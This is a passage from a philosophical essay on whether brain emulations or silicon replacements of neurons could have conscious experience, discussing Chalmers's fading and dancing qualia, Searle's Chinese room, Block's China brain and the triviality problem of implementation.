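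The parity argument defeats an objection to conscious silicon, but it doesn't show that silicon can be conscious. Before anyone understood magnetism, people were equally unable to explain how a lodestone could attract iron and how it could attract copper. By trying both metals, they learnt that lodestones attract iron and don't noticeably attract copper. We can't test silicon for experience in the same way. Each of us knows from our own case that at least one brain has experience, but, as Chalmers says, we have no "consciousness meter" to hold up to a chip.

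Chalmers therefore adds the premise that we know of no principled difference between biological and nonbiological systems that suggests only biological ones can be conscious, so our default attitude should be that both can. The strength of this premise depends on whether we would recognise such a difference. Neurons and chips differ in many ways, such as their chemistry, but we have no agreed theory for deciding whether any of these differences matters to consciousness. A sceptic could fairly reply that one of them could matter without our knowing it. Chalmers doesn't rest his case on the default, and also offers an argument about gradually replacing a brain's parts.

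Chalmers also starts from a perfect copy, in which a computational element duplicates the behaviour of each neuron, and other elements do the same for smaller parts of the brain "to the extent that these are relevant". For his argument, he assumes that the builders already know what is relevant, and the parity argument doesn't help them find out.

### Knowing what to copy

Someone who copied the cards without ever having seen a loom at work might reproduce their colours carefully and ignore the holes. The main reply to the argument from copying is that builders of brains are in a similar position, and that they could learn what to include only from an explanation of how brains produce minds. This reply doesn't depend on silicon being unsuitable.

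In *Is the mind a program?*, Euan McLean disputes the claim that an ordinary computer, small enough to fit on the Earth's surface and running as fast as a brain, could have the same experience as that brain. He grants that the brain's physics fixes every detail of its experience. But he says the computer's builders would have to find an abstraction, meaning a description that omits most of the physical detail. It must be simple enough to run, be causally closed, and encode the experience.

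To state the last two conditions exactly, let s be the complete physical state of a brain and s⁺ its state a moment later. As before, E(s) is the experience, but d(s) is now whatever description the program uses. For any two states s₁ and s₂, with the same signals arriving from the senses:

closure: if d(s₁) = d(s₂), then d(s₁⁺) = d(s₂⁺)

encoding: if d(s₁) = d(s₂), then E(s₁) = E(s₂)

Closure is a strict form of scale separation. It requires that two brains with the same description now also have the same description a moment later. Otherwise, no program that worked from the description alone could be right about both. Encoding means that nothing omitted from the description makes a difference to experience.

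McLean argues that no description of the brain meets all three conditions. A description of only the firing of neurons is simple, but it isn't closed, because many other things affect when neurons fire. One of his examples is ATP, which cells use as fuel. ATP also carries signals between brain cells, and it breaks down into adenosine, which makes neurons less likely to fire and seems to make us sleepy. If the program tracks ATP, it must also track whatever affects how ATP moves, including temperature, and it soon becomes too complicated to run.

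McLean thinks evolution probably produced a tangle of this kind. Engineers keep software separate from hardware so that many different machines can run the same program, but a brain never has to run another brain's program, and keeping the levels separate takes energy. He compares natural selection to a hurried programmer who patches each new feature into the existing code.

The economist Robin Hanson expects the opposite in a passage from *The Age of Em*, which Steven Byrnes quotes in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023). Hanson argues that a brain's main function is to turn incoming signals into outgoing ones. Because evolution made it do this reliably, he expects the physical quantities that carry the signals to be well insulated from other activity in the tissue. He points to artificial ears and eyes, which already let some deaf people hear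 and some blind people see. These devices are good evidence that some signals can be separated from the tissue that carries them. But they work at the edge of the nervous system, where engineers knew roughly what signals to supply, and we know much less about the signals in most of the brain.

McLean's argument also has a weakness. He lists many mechanisms that could affect neurons but doesn't show how large their effects are. Some readers objected in the comments that fluctuations in ATP might be noise, and that even a laptop isn't perfectly closed, since a faulty wire can change what it does. McLean agreed that closure comes in degrees, but replied that with so many mechanisms, at least one probably matters. Another reader pointed out that the argument applies only to an exact replica of one person's mind, not to a conscious emulation of some kind. McLean agreed, saying he was disputing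 the claim that an emulation would have the same experience as the original. This concession is important because an emulation could have a mind without having exactly the original's experience. One commenter would accept a copy that differed from him no more than he differs from himself when he is badly short of sleep.

Even if a good enough level of description exists, the builders have to find it. Byrnes, who writes about AI based on the brain, doubts they can without reverse-engineering the brain, that is, working out what its parts are for and how they work. He contrasts two projects that start with a human connectome. In one, researchers measure how every type of neuron responds to its inputs, and the finished program is a gigantic list of neurons, their properties and their connections. In the other, they work out how the brain learns and performs its other functions, write this as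 readable code, and then fill in one person's memories and habits from a scan. Byrnes would like the first project to succeed, partly because an unreadable copy would be hard to tamper with, but he doesn't expect it to.

His best example concerns breastfeeding. While young are suckling, certain neurons in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, fire together every few minutes and release a pulse of the hormone oxytocin, which makes the milk flow. Researchers could not explain how the neurons fired together, since neither synapses nor electrical junctions linked them. Explaining the pulses took about twenty more years. A model published in 2008 reproduced them by having the neurons release chemicals from their dendrites, the branches on which neurons usually receive signals. Someone who knew what these cells were for could have written a rule that releases a pulse every few minutes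 during suckling, but building the pulses up from the cells would have required knowing about the chemicals, which there was no obvious reason to look for.

Another example is taste aversion. A person who feels sick a few hours after eating something new may come to dislike its taste, but not if the sickness comes within minutes or only after several days. Researchers have found neurons in which a new taste sets off chemical changes that start after 15 to 30 minutes and last for hours. Scientists who assumed a neuron's response depended only on the last few seconds would get baffling results. Byrnes concludes that until a model reproduces the right behaviour, its builders have a bad model and "no clue how to fix it".

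He also quotes a history of neuroscience, which he admits he hasn't checked, on a cluster of about thirty neurons that controls rhythmic movements in a lobster's stomach. According to that history, decades of work have not fully explained how these neurons produce their rhythms. Sandberg and Bostrom mention the same cluster as one of the few networks for which models come close to the complexity of the real thing. Both claims could be true, because we might be able to copy a circuit we can't explain, and non-organicism is only the claim that we can copy it. But the example shows how hard the work is, even with thirty neurons whose function is known. According to Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist quoted in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, researchers have used wiring diagrams and existing knowledge of circuits to infer what individual neurons do,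 but doing this for a whole brain is harder because we don't know what most circuits do.

Byrnes asks for an explanation of function. Knowing what every circuit contributes to behaviour would solve what Chalmers calls the easy problems, but not the hard problem of why any of it comes with experience. If Byrnes is right, builders must find out how the brain works before they can copy it, but they might succeed without solving the hard problem.

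### Below the neuron

Mandelbaum gives critics of emulation a more philosophical argument. He finds it implausible that the chemicals a connectome leaves out could alter the basic function of every neuron without affecting any mental state. He concludes that we must accept either the biological theory of consciousness or subneural functionalism.

Both theories are bad for emulation. If the biological theory is true, a computer model would have no experience, however detailed it was. If subneural functionalism is true, a model could have experience, but its builders would have to copy parts smaller than neurons. Mandelbaum says emulation was appealing because it needed less data and let us avoid working out how the whole brain functions. At lower levels, he argues, we would have to both know and record more, and a molecule-for-molecule copy might be impossible to compute. He claims only that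 the biological theory remains one of the few serious theories we have, not that it is true.

This is a strong argument against the view that the wiring is enough, but subneural functionalism is less of a problem for the roadmap than Mandelbaum suggests. Level 5 already includes chemical modulation, and level 6 includes neurotransmitter concentrations, so much of the workshop's preferred range lies below the neuron. Mandelbaum says that subneural functionalism contradicts non-organicism, but Sandberg and Bostrom expect lower levels to require less understanding from builders, though more data and computing. A subneural functionalist can therefore still believe in copying without understanding, but may have to stop hoping for it soon. The biological theory is a much more serious problem, because no amount of extra detail would help.

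Mandelbaum's suggestion that an emulation without experience might also lack desires and beliefs matters in practice. An upload (an emulation of a particular person's brain) is supposed to get its goals from the original brain, so nobody designs them. Without desires, it would do nothing of its own accord. Mandelbaum also gives what he calls a more exotic argument about beliefs, that evidence against them hurts, and that a state which never hurt in this way might not count as a belief. An upload without beliefs or desires would be a giant calculator that nobody understood. We couldn't reason with it as we do with people, so we would have to study its workings after all to make it do anything.

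The argument seems to combine two cases. If the builders leave out chemicals that drive motivation, the upload may well sit idle, but the builders would notice and could try to add the missing chemicals. If they reproduce every causal step and only the feeling is missing, the simulated neurons will still move the simulated arm towards the glass of water. We might refuse to call this wanting a drink if we think wanting has to feel like something. Mandelbaum's worry about beliefs and desires applies to the second case only if feeling is essential to them.

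### Copying too much

Someone who doesn't know which features of the loom's cards matter could copy every feature, including colour, thickness and smell. People who work in biostasis, the preservation of bodies or brains after death in the hope of later revival, reason similarly. According to *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), they disagree about how much detail a future scan will have to capture. Because nobody can settle the question yet, most of them favour preserving as much of the brain's molecular structure as possible.

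Preserving everything in a brain is far easier than scanning and running it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would take up at least 2 zettabytes (2 trillion gigabytes), and the electron microscopes that usually produce such images record very little about molecules. Linssen and Koene (2025) write in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that halving the time between a model's steps typically doubles the computing, and that the time needed to fit a model to its data rises steeply as the number of interacting variables grows. Sandberg and Bostrom think that simulating every particle would plausibly be enough even if the mind depends on quantum effects, but they doubt that anyone could run such a simulation, or even scan a brain that finely. Builders can therefore avoid choosing a level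 of detail only to the extent that they can scan and simulate the extra detail.

A more practical plan is to start with too much detail and remove what turns out not to matter. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend doing this in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can collect the wiring, the molecules and the activity from the same animal. They call which details are essential a "strictly empirical" question. For human emulations, Linssen and Koene suggest comparing the model with the original on a wide range of tests, including tests of neural firing patterns, mazes, language and personal memories. If the modellers simplify the neurons and the model still scores as well, they can keep the simplification. Other simplifications can cause errors, such as time steps so long that the model's neurons start to fire in unison when they shouldn't.

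This largely answers the demand for an explanation in advance, at least for behaviour, because the builders would find out what matters by copying. But Byrnes worries that they might never get a first version that works well enough to simplify. Linssen and Koene also warn that some biological processes may affect behaviour in ways that are very hard to detect without specific tests, and they regard even a comprehensive set of tests as necessary but not sufficient.

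The tests are much less useful for judging experience. They can show that a description is close to satisfying the closure condition, meaning that it predicts the brain's activity well, but not that it satisfies encoding. Two laptops can run the same program bit for bit while one gets much hotter than the other. A description in bits predicts the next bits perfectly but omits the temperature. If experience depends on some detail below the chosen level, builders could replace that detail with a formula for its effects on the neurons and get the same score on every test. In a related objection to training an artificial network on a brain's inputs and outputs, a commenter on Byrnes's post says that consciousness isn't one of the outputs.

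The loss wouldn't show in what the emulation says. People say "that hurts" because something hurts, but the formula would make the emulation say it too. A functionalist would reply that if the formula does everything the missing detail did, nothing that matters is missing. Chalmers could agree, because he thinks the laws of nature attach experience to functional organisation. Their opponents deny this, and the test scores would be the same whoever was right. So builders may learn from tests of behaviour how much detail they need for reasoning and memory, but whether the same amount is enough for experience depends on which side of the philosophical dispute is right. Cautious builders could keep more detail than the tests require, but without a theory of experience they couldn't say how much more would be enough.

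## Thought experiments that keep the organisation and change the material

If builders replace some chemical detail of the brain with a formula for its effects on the neurons, the emulation will pass the same tests whether or not that detail mattered to experience. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues that it can't have mattered, as long as the brain's parts still affect one another as before. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the throb of a headache. A system with absent qualia would be organised exactly like a person but feel nothing, and one with inverted qualia might see blue where the person sees red. Chalmers argues that neither is likely to be possible under our laws of nature.

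He defends what he calls the principle of organisational invariance: any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious system has experiences of exactly the same kind. A system's functional organisation is like a machine table, but it gives each component its own states and its own rule. For n components in states s₁ to sₙ, with input I, each component i has a rule fᵢ:

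sᵢ(t+1) = fᵢ(s₁(t), …, sₙ(t), I(t))

A further rule gives the system's output. "Fine-grained" means detailed enough to determine how the system would behave in any circumstances, and Chalmers thinks a neuron-by-neuron description is probably enough. The two systems must also be in corresponding states at the time, since a woman's sleeping twin doesn't share her waking experiences.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

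Chalmers believes that silicon can have experience, but he begins by assuming that it cannot. There could then be a system with exactly his organisation but with chips for neurons and no experience. He calls this system Robot. He pictures himself at a basketball game, with players in bright red and yellow, a shouting crowd and a throbbing headache, and asks what the systems between himself and Robot would experience.

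First, a chip replaces a single neuron. Converters turn the electrical and chemical signals that reach it into digital ones, the chip computes what the neuron would have done, and more converters pass the result to the neighbouring neurons. Once a neighbouring neuron has also been replaced, a wire can link the two chips directly. The replacement spreads until no neurons are left. The organisation stays the same throughout, so every system in the series behaves as Chalmers would.

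Replacing 1 per cent of a human brain's neurons with chips would take about 860 million chips. Chalmers presumes that a system with so few of its neurons replaced would have experiences much like his own. When all the neurons have been replaced, the system is Robot, which cheers and complains about its headache but, by assumption, feels nothing. Experience must therefore disappear somewhere between these two systems, either suddenly or gradually.

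If experience disappears suddenly as chips replace neurons, a single neuron makes the difference between rich experience and none. We could make the experience blink on and off by switching between that neuron and its chip. We could also replace the neuron bit by bit, and then a few molecules would make the difference. Chalmers knows of no fundamental law with a jump like this. Some physical systems are extremely sensitive to small changes, but even in those, intermediate causes have intermediate effects. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that the blinking alone is less strange than it sounds, because ordinary consciousness may come in separate frames with gaps that nobody notices. That doesn't make it easier to believe that one particular neuron could make the difference between rich experience and none.

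If experience fades gradually, a system about halfway through the replacement, which Chalmers calls Joe, will still have some experience but much less than before.

| Share replaced | What the system says | Its experience if experience fades | Its experience if Chalmers is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | The uniforms are bright red and my head is throbbing | Bright red and a throbbing head, or very nearly | Bright red and a throbbing head |
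| 50 per cent (Joe) | The same | Perhaps a faded pink and a mild twinge | The same |
| 100 per cent (Robot) | The same | None | The same |

Joe would be wrong about almost everything he was experiencing. He would insist that he saw many shades of red when most of them looked alike to him, and complain about the noise when he heard only a distant rumble. He would also believe what he said, if whatever plays the role of a judgement in his thinking counts as one. Yet he is awake, attentive and as rational as Chalmers. People can usually tell what they are experiencing when nothing is wrong with their thinking, and Chalmers finds it very implausible that Joe could not. He concludes that experience probably doesn't fade at all, in which case Robot has experience, contrary to the original assumption.

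When we fall asleep, our abilities fade along with our experience, and a drowsy person doesn't usually believe that she is wide awake. Some people with brain damage deny that they are blind, and so are badly mistaken about their experience. Chalmers replies that their ability to form beliefs is impaired, whereas Joe's works as well as anyone's.

### A switch between two circuits

The argument so far doesn't rule out inverted qualia. If Chalmers sees red and his silicon copy sees blue, the systems between them could see intermediate colours without being wrong about how vivid or varied their experiences were. Chalmers therefore has another argument, called dancing qualia.

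Chalmers imagines a series of systems with 0, 10, 20 per cent and so on up to 100 per cent of their neurons replaced by chips. If the first sees red and the last sees blue, at least one neighbouring pair must have noticeably different experiences, because red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable steps to lead from one to the other. Chalmers supposes that he is one of this pair and sees red, while the other, Bill, sees blue. The only physical difference between them is that Bill has chips where Chalmers has a certain tenth of his neurons.

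Chalmers then imagines that surgeons install a copy of Bill's chips in his head as a backup circuit, with a switch that connects either the neurons or the chips to the rest of his brain. While the neurons are connected, he sees a red apple on his desk. When he flips the switch, he becomes a system just like Bill, so the apple should look blue to him. If he flips it back and forth, the colour should alternate between red and blue. But his organisation is exactly as it would have been without the switch, so he never flinches, exclaims or thinks that something odd has happened. Chalmers finds it even harder to believe that someone could miss such a change while looking straight at it than that Joe could be wrong about his experience.

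The same set-up works against absent qualia if the experience changes from vivid to faint instead of from red to blue. In 1995 Chalmers found this argument more convincing than the fading qualia argument, but Mogensen reports that Chalmers had reversed his preference by 2010.

Chalmers also argues that if material could matter in this way, our own experiences might be changing all the time without our noticing, because the molecules in our neurons are constantly replaced while the neurons keep doing the same job. This argument is less persuasive, because someone who thinks that experience needs living neurons can reply that a neuron with new molecules is still a living neuron and a chip isn't.

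Chalmers admits a few gaps in the argument. It doesn't rule out a shift between two very similar reds, because the shift could escape notice. We also can't swap circuits between systems that run at very different speeds without first slowing one down. And the switch can't control much more than a quarter of the brain, because it might then create a new person with no earlier experience to compare.

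### What the conclusion covers

The principle applies only to systems that share the fine-grained organisation of a conscious one, so it doesn't cover Block's lookup table or a model that leaves out causal steps. It implies that if one system with a given organisation has experience, any other system with that organisation does too, but we can't use it to work out which forms of organisation come with experience. It also applies to exact copies, whereas a real emulation would match a brain only to within some error. Chalmers calls his case for the principle a plausibility argument and doesn't claim to have proved it.

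The necessity is natural rather than logical. Experience accompanies organisation under the laws of our world, but under different laws it might not. Chalmers therefore allows that the cases of Joe and Robot are intelligible, and that logic does not require even a brain to have experience. He calls this view nonreductive functionalism, and both physicalists and dualists can accept it.

If he is right, builders don't need to know why a brain has experience to copy its experience. They could omit any detail that affects neither behaviour nor the causal steps that produce it without changing the experience. Tests would, in principle, reveal the details that do affect behaviour or those steps.

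### From chips to a program

So far the argument applies only to the silicon brain. To extend it to an emulation on an ordinary computer, Chalmers needs the further claim that a system can keep its causal organisation when its components are no longer separate working parts.

Chalmers argues for it by extending the series. This time tiny people, instead of chips, take over from the neurons one by one, each receiving signals and sending on what the neuron would have sent. The earlier reasoning about Joe applies again, so the resulting network of people should have experience. Next, one person does the work of two neurons, then of four, and so on, keeping a written record of each neuron's state, until a single clerk does everything with a huge stack of paper. The clerk corresponds to the computer's processor and the paper to its memory. Chalmers holds that if the marks on the paper still affect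 one another in the original pattern, the system has the original experience, but the clerk, who only updates the marks, does not.

This step is weaker than the replacement by chips. A clerk who updated one neuron per second would need about 2,700 years to go through a human brain once, so no such system could react in time to events at a basketball game. Chalmers can reply that speed alone is unlikely to make a difference. The larger problem is whether the system has the same causal organisation as the brain, as his conclusion requires. Like the numbers in a computer's memory, the marks affect one another only through whatever reads and rewrites them. Chalmers counts this as the same causal organisation. Many who would accept that the silicon brain has a mind disagree, including some who object that simulating a brain does not produce a mind, just as simulating a storm does not make anyone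 wet.

### The population of China and the water pipes

If Chalmers is right, a large crowd of people passing messages could have an experience that none of them has individually. Many people find this absurd, and philosophers had used such cases to argue against functionalism well before he wrote.

In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block imagines a body that looks human but takes its instructions by radio from the people of China. Each citizen carries out one entry in a machine table that describes you, though people often retell the story with each citizen playing a neuron. Satellites display a letter that shows the system's current state. One citizen, for example, waits until the letter is G and input 17 arrives, then sends output 191 and changes the letter to M. Block thinks a system of a billion citizens might match your functional organisation for an hour. He doubts that there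 would be anything it is like to be this system. If there isn't, being in pain can't just be a matter of being in a certain machine-table state.

Paul and Patricia Churchland objected that a billion people would be far too few. According to Sayan's *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (1987), they put the number required at 10³⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ or more, which is too many for anyone to grasp intuitively. The number is so large because a table needs an entry for every state of the whole system, and a hundred million parts that can each be on or off already have roughly that many states between them.

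Block's example, as it stands, also has little bearing on brain emulation, because his citizens follow a table for the whole person and nothing in the system need correspond to your neurons. He acknowledges that we may doubt the system has a mind partly because we reasonably think our mental states depend on our own psychology or neurophysiology, which the system need not share. He contrasts it with a case in which tiny people fly spaceships that behave exactly like electrons and protons. After some years of eating and breathing matter made from these ships, a colonist would consist mainly of them. Block thinks she would feel pain as before, because her synapses would work as they always had. He therefore doesn't think that having people as parts prevents a system from having a mind.

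The version with a citizen for each neuron is a better test. In *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson discuss a population that runs a program at the level of neurons. They agree that this is unrealistic, since China has too few people, the process would be far too slow and the citizens would get bored. But they think it is fair to ask whether the system would have a mind like ours, because we can understand the description. If it wouldn't, they say, almost every kind of functionalism is false.

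Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, gives a similar example about understanding. In his Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese follows English rules for matching Chinese characters and produces excellent answers to questions he can't read. Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Some critics gave the brain simulator reply, that a program would understand Chinese if it simulated the firing of neurons at the synapses of a Chinese speaker. Searle answered by giving the man a set of water pipes in which each connection corresponds to one of the speaker's synapses. The man looks up which valves to open and close, and a Chinese answer comes out at the far end after all the right "firings". According to Searle, neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He replies to anyone who thinks the two together understand it that the man could in principle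 learn the whole layout and work the valves in his imagination, and still not understand a word.

Searle says the simulation copies only "the formal shadow cast by the sequence of synapses" and leaves out the brain's power to produce mental states. He doesn't say that only neurons have this power. In his view, an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours would think, and whether one with a different chemistry could think is an empirical question.

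### Replies from functionalists

The usual reply to Searle is that the man is only one part of the system, and a whole can have properties that its parts lack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes the philosopher Jack Copeland on a variant in which a gymnasium full of people simulates a network. None of the people understands Chinese, but it doesn't follow that the simulation as a whole fails to understand it. The same reasoning applies to the citizens of China and the lengths of pipe.

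Searle has the man memorise everything, and other critics reply that there would then be two minds in one head. David Cole supports this by imagining a program that answers questions in Chinese and Korean, with different memories and opinions in each language, and whose Chinese speaker denies knowing any Korean. These two speakers can't both be the mind of the man who runs the program, so perhaps neither is. His ignorance of Chinese would then be no more relevant than a processor's. The physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that such an understanding could exist without affecting the man's own consciousness. The critics' replies show that the man's ignorance doesn't establish Searle's conclusion about the system, but they give no positive reason to think that the system understands anything.

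Chalmers defends the idea that crowds or pipes could produce experience much as he does for silicon, by pointing out that neurons seem no more likely to produce it. Block agrees, but points out that we know brains can have experience and don't know this about crowds. He also says that such a system would scream and wince because its designers made it mimic us, so we don't need to suppose it feels pain to explain its behaviour. Someone who accepts the replacement argument can answer both points by starting with a brain that has experience and asking at what stage the experience could disappear as people take over from the neurons.

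### Fading behind unchanged behaviour

Searle considered neural replacement in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), and Chalmers quotes his description of what might happen. As the chips spread, the patient finds that she is going blind. Doctors hold up a red object and ask what she sees. She wants to cry out that she can't see anything, but she hears her voice say, beyond her control, that she sees a red object. Her experience then shrinks to nothing while her behaviour stays the same. Unlike Joe, this patient knows the truth about her experience but can't express it.

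Chalmers replies that nothing in the workings of her brain would correspond to her horror or her wish to cry out. The remaining neurons do exactly what they did when she had ordinary thoughts about the red object. The chips duplicate what the missing neurons did, and Searle would hardly say that the chips are thinking the new thoughts. This seems right, and the case still open to Searle is then Joe's, in which beliefs stay the same as experience fades.

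Searle also mentions that the chips might gradually paralyse the patient or impair her in some other way. Chalmers says this is irrelevant to the principle, because the chips would have failed to preserve her organisation. The impairment would still matter to anyone who hoped to build such a brain.

Other critics accept that Joe could exist and deny that he is so implausible. According to Mogensen, Block argued in 2023 that something is wrong with Joe, because his introspection gives false results. Chalmers says that Joe is healthy because he functions exactly as a healthy person does, but Block regards this as begging the question, since they disagree partly about whether health is only a matter of functioning. Also, if we dismiss Robot's reports of vivid experience because it runs on chips, it isn't clear why we should expect Joe's to be more reliable when he runs half on chips.

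Mogensen instead suggests that partway through the series it becomes indeterminate whether the system has the original vivid experience, just as it is indeterminate whether some men with thinning hair are bald. At that stage the system definitely has no other experience, such as a faded pink, and later it definitely has none at all. On this view, no single replacement takes the system from definitely having the experience to definitely lacking it, and nobody is ever definitely wrong about seeing pink.

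He supports this with a biological view on which an experience is a pattern of activity across the whole brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity. The response is consistent, but it implies that there may be no fact about whether Joe feels anything, which some people will find harder to accept than a conscious chip. Mogensen claims to have shown only that Chalmers's argument doesn't prove that silicon has experience, not that silicon lacks it.

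### Whether anything could replace a neuron

Rosa Cao questions whether anything other than a brain could have a brain's organisation. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), she argues that what neurons do depends so closely on their chemistry that it greatly limits what else could do it. An engineer can easily imagine a chip that either fires or doesn't, but neurons do more than that. They respond to chemicals, such as the gas nitric oxide, that spread through the tissue without crossing a synapse. Parts of a neuron can release signals locally when the cell as a whole doesn't fire. Neurons also change their own future responses, and they work with glia, the other cells of the brain, which help to control the synapses. Because the brain evolved, the ways it uses energy and carries information are thoroughly mixed.

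A replacement would have to do all of this fast enough. Cao notes that simulating even one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation, so some simulations that are possible in theory might be intractable. She is more hopeful about copying narrow abilities under restricted conditions.

This view is compatible with organisational invariance, as Cao says. Chalmers claims that whatever has a brain's organisation has its experience. If Cao is right, perhaps only brains have that organisation. In reply to a similar objection, Chalmers grants that if silicon can't duplicate what neurons do, the principle doesn't apply to silicon. He also says that if glia matter, we can replace them too. But Cao disputes his assumption that a replacement is possible in principle, even if some practical obstacle, such as a lack of room in the skull, prevents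 it.

Her objection is strongest against a brain that is half chips, because the remaining neurons need real chemicals from their neighbours. A chip beside a living neuron would have to detect and release nitric oxide. A program that simulated the whole brain could represent the gas with numbers, though it would still need enough computing power to work out the gas's effects. The argument that such a program has a mind also relies more heavily on the step from chips to software, which is the weakest part of Chalmers's case.

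### What intuitions can settle

If we can coherently describe a crowd that has a brain's organisation but no experience, that counts against the functionalist claim that pain simply is a functional state. But it doesn't tell us whether such a crowd would lack experience under the laws of our world. Chalmers compares this to physics, where we can imagine a world in which relativity is false, but that is no evidence that it is false in ours.

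Block is cautious about his own example. People once found it obvious that the Earth stands still, and he says we should distrust such intuitions unless a principled argument supports them. He thinks an absurd consequence justifies rejecting a theory only if we have no independent reason to believe the consequence, can't explain the absurdity away, and have no good reason to believe the theory. The replacement argument is meant to give us a good reason to believe the theory, so the feeling that a crowd can't have experience isn't enough to answer it.

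Chalmers also relies on a judgement about plausibility. He appeals to a general pattern, that rational and attentive people are not hugely mistaken about what they are experiencing, rather than to an intuition that a chip has experience. But everyone we have observed has a brain made of neurons. If experience depends on neurons, the pattern might hold only while the neurons are in place, and we should expect it to break down in a case like Joe's. The argument shows that those who deny experience to silicon have to accept something strange about Joe, or about the boundary between having experience and lacking it, but it can't rule out that something strange is true.

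Carrying out the experiment would not settle the matter either. Chalmers says that if surgeons installed the switch in his head, he would report that the apple stayed red throughout, and he thinks others would find this hard to dispute. But his opponents would expect him to say the same even if the colour had changed, since both circuits affect his speech in the same way. Some researchers have proposed other ways of joining a brain to a machine, hoping to get a report that depends on what the machine experiences.

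## Whether a simulated mind is a mind

An emulation on an ordinary computer also faces a simpler objection. Searle pointed out in 1980 that nobody expects a computer simulation of a fire to burn down the neighbourhood, or a simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched, so why should a simulated brain have a mind? In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) hold that, in principle, a program can reproduce the form of a process without the process taking place.

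The usual reply is that some simulations do produce the real thing. A program that simulates an adding machine turns no wheels, but it still adds 27 and 35 to get 62, and a shopkeeper could put the answer on a bill. Anything that gets from numbers to their sum is adding, whatever it is made of. A storm, however, consists of moving air and water, so a computer that contains neither doesn't contain a storm. The question is therefore whether a mind is more like addition or more like a storm.

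Simulating some mental activities seems to be enough to perform them, as with arithmetic. If an emulation of Bertha's brain works out which train she should catch, it seems to have actually worked this out. It is less clear whether the same is true of experience. A functionalist thinks pain is like a sum, which a simulation can actually compute, while someone who holds Block's biological theory thinks it is like a storm, which a simulation only represents. Neither comparison is evidence, because we need a view about what pain is before we can choose between them. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* points out that simulated water can make a simulated body float and can dissolve simulated salt, so the fact that the computer stays dry doesn't show that the simulation does nothing that water does. An opponent will answer that nothing in the computer floats or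 dissolves, and that there are only numbers which people interpret as floating and dissolving.

Searle later made a similar point about computation in general, arguing in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* that physics alone doesn't make anything a symbol. On his view, the marks in the adding machine's window are numbers because people use them that way. If he is right, Bertha's headache differs from simulated arithmetic, which is arithmetic only for the shopkeeper, because her headache hurts whether or not anyone is reading her brain.

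### A clock that passes for a ticket machine

Putnam had once proposed that pain is a state in a machine table, but he later argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary open physical system implements every machine with a finite number of states, as long as we can choose which physical states count as which machine states. This is called the triviality problem, and it implies that a clock would have a mind if following the right table were enough for one.

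For example, suppose a machine sells a ticket for three coins. It starts in state A. The first coin moves it to B, the second moves it to C, and the third makes it issue a ticket and return to A. If nobody puts in a coin, it stays in the same state. Now suppose a customer puts in coins at 12:00, 12:02 and 12:03, and there is a clock nearby. If we call the clock's state A when it shows 12:00 or 12:04, B when it shows 12:01 or 12:02, and C when it shows 12:03, the clock goes through the same states as the machine.

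| Time | Coin? | State of the machine | Label on the clock | State of the machine if nobody had put in a coin at 12:02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Yes | A | A | A |
| 12:01 | No | B | B | B |
| 12:02 | Yes | B | B | B |
| 12:03 | Yes | C | C | B |
| 12:04 | No | A | A | C |

Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that an implementation must also match what the machine would have done with other inputs. If the customer had kept her coin at 12:02, the machine would have been in state B at 12:03 and state C at 12:04. The clock would still have shown 12:03 and 12:04, which we labeled C and A. The labels fit only the series of coins we chose them for, so the clock doesn't implement the machine.

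This reply needs some strengthening, because we could replace the clock with a camera that films every coin as it goes in. We label the film A if it shows zero, three or six coins, B if it shows one, four or seven, and C if it shows two, five or eight. These labels are right whatever the customer does, although the camera only records. Similarly, if we ignore chance, someone could in principle label every possible film of what Bertha sees and hears with the state it would leave her brain in.

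Chalmers's account of implementation can exclude the film because it requires each component of the organisation to correspond to a part of the physical system, and nothing in the film corresponds to a particular neuron. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (2025) starts from this account and asks which mappings we should allow among those that are faithful to causes and counterfactuals. It finds that this question is closely related to what a system's states represent. So the counterfactual test excludes trivial mappings like the one for the clock, but it may leave more than one mapping.

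Tim Maudlin objected in 1989 that experience does not seem like something that could depend on what a system would have done with other inputs. Two devices could go through exactly the same motions, while only one has spare machinery that would have handled other inputs. If the spare machinery does nothing, it is hard to see why it should affect what either device experiences. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* answers that a part counts only if it helps produce what the system is actually doing, so disconnected backup machinery makes no difference. This rule handles Maudlin's example, but it isn't clear how strictly to apply it, since a brain also has neurons that stay silent during a given experience.

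### The mapmaker

In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026) argues that no program can have experience, because a physical process is a computation only when someone who already has experience interprets it as one. He regards a computation as a way of describing a physical process, and the fallacy in his title is to mistake that description for a physical process. He is mainly concerned with AI, but he applies the argument to any program, including a simulation of a brain.

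He starts from the standard definition of implementation. Physical laws take a machine from state p to state p′, and an algorithm goes from abstract state A to abstract state A′. The machine implements the algorithm if some mapping f matches the two:

f(p) = A and f(p′) = A′

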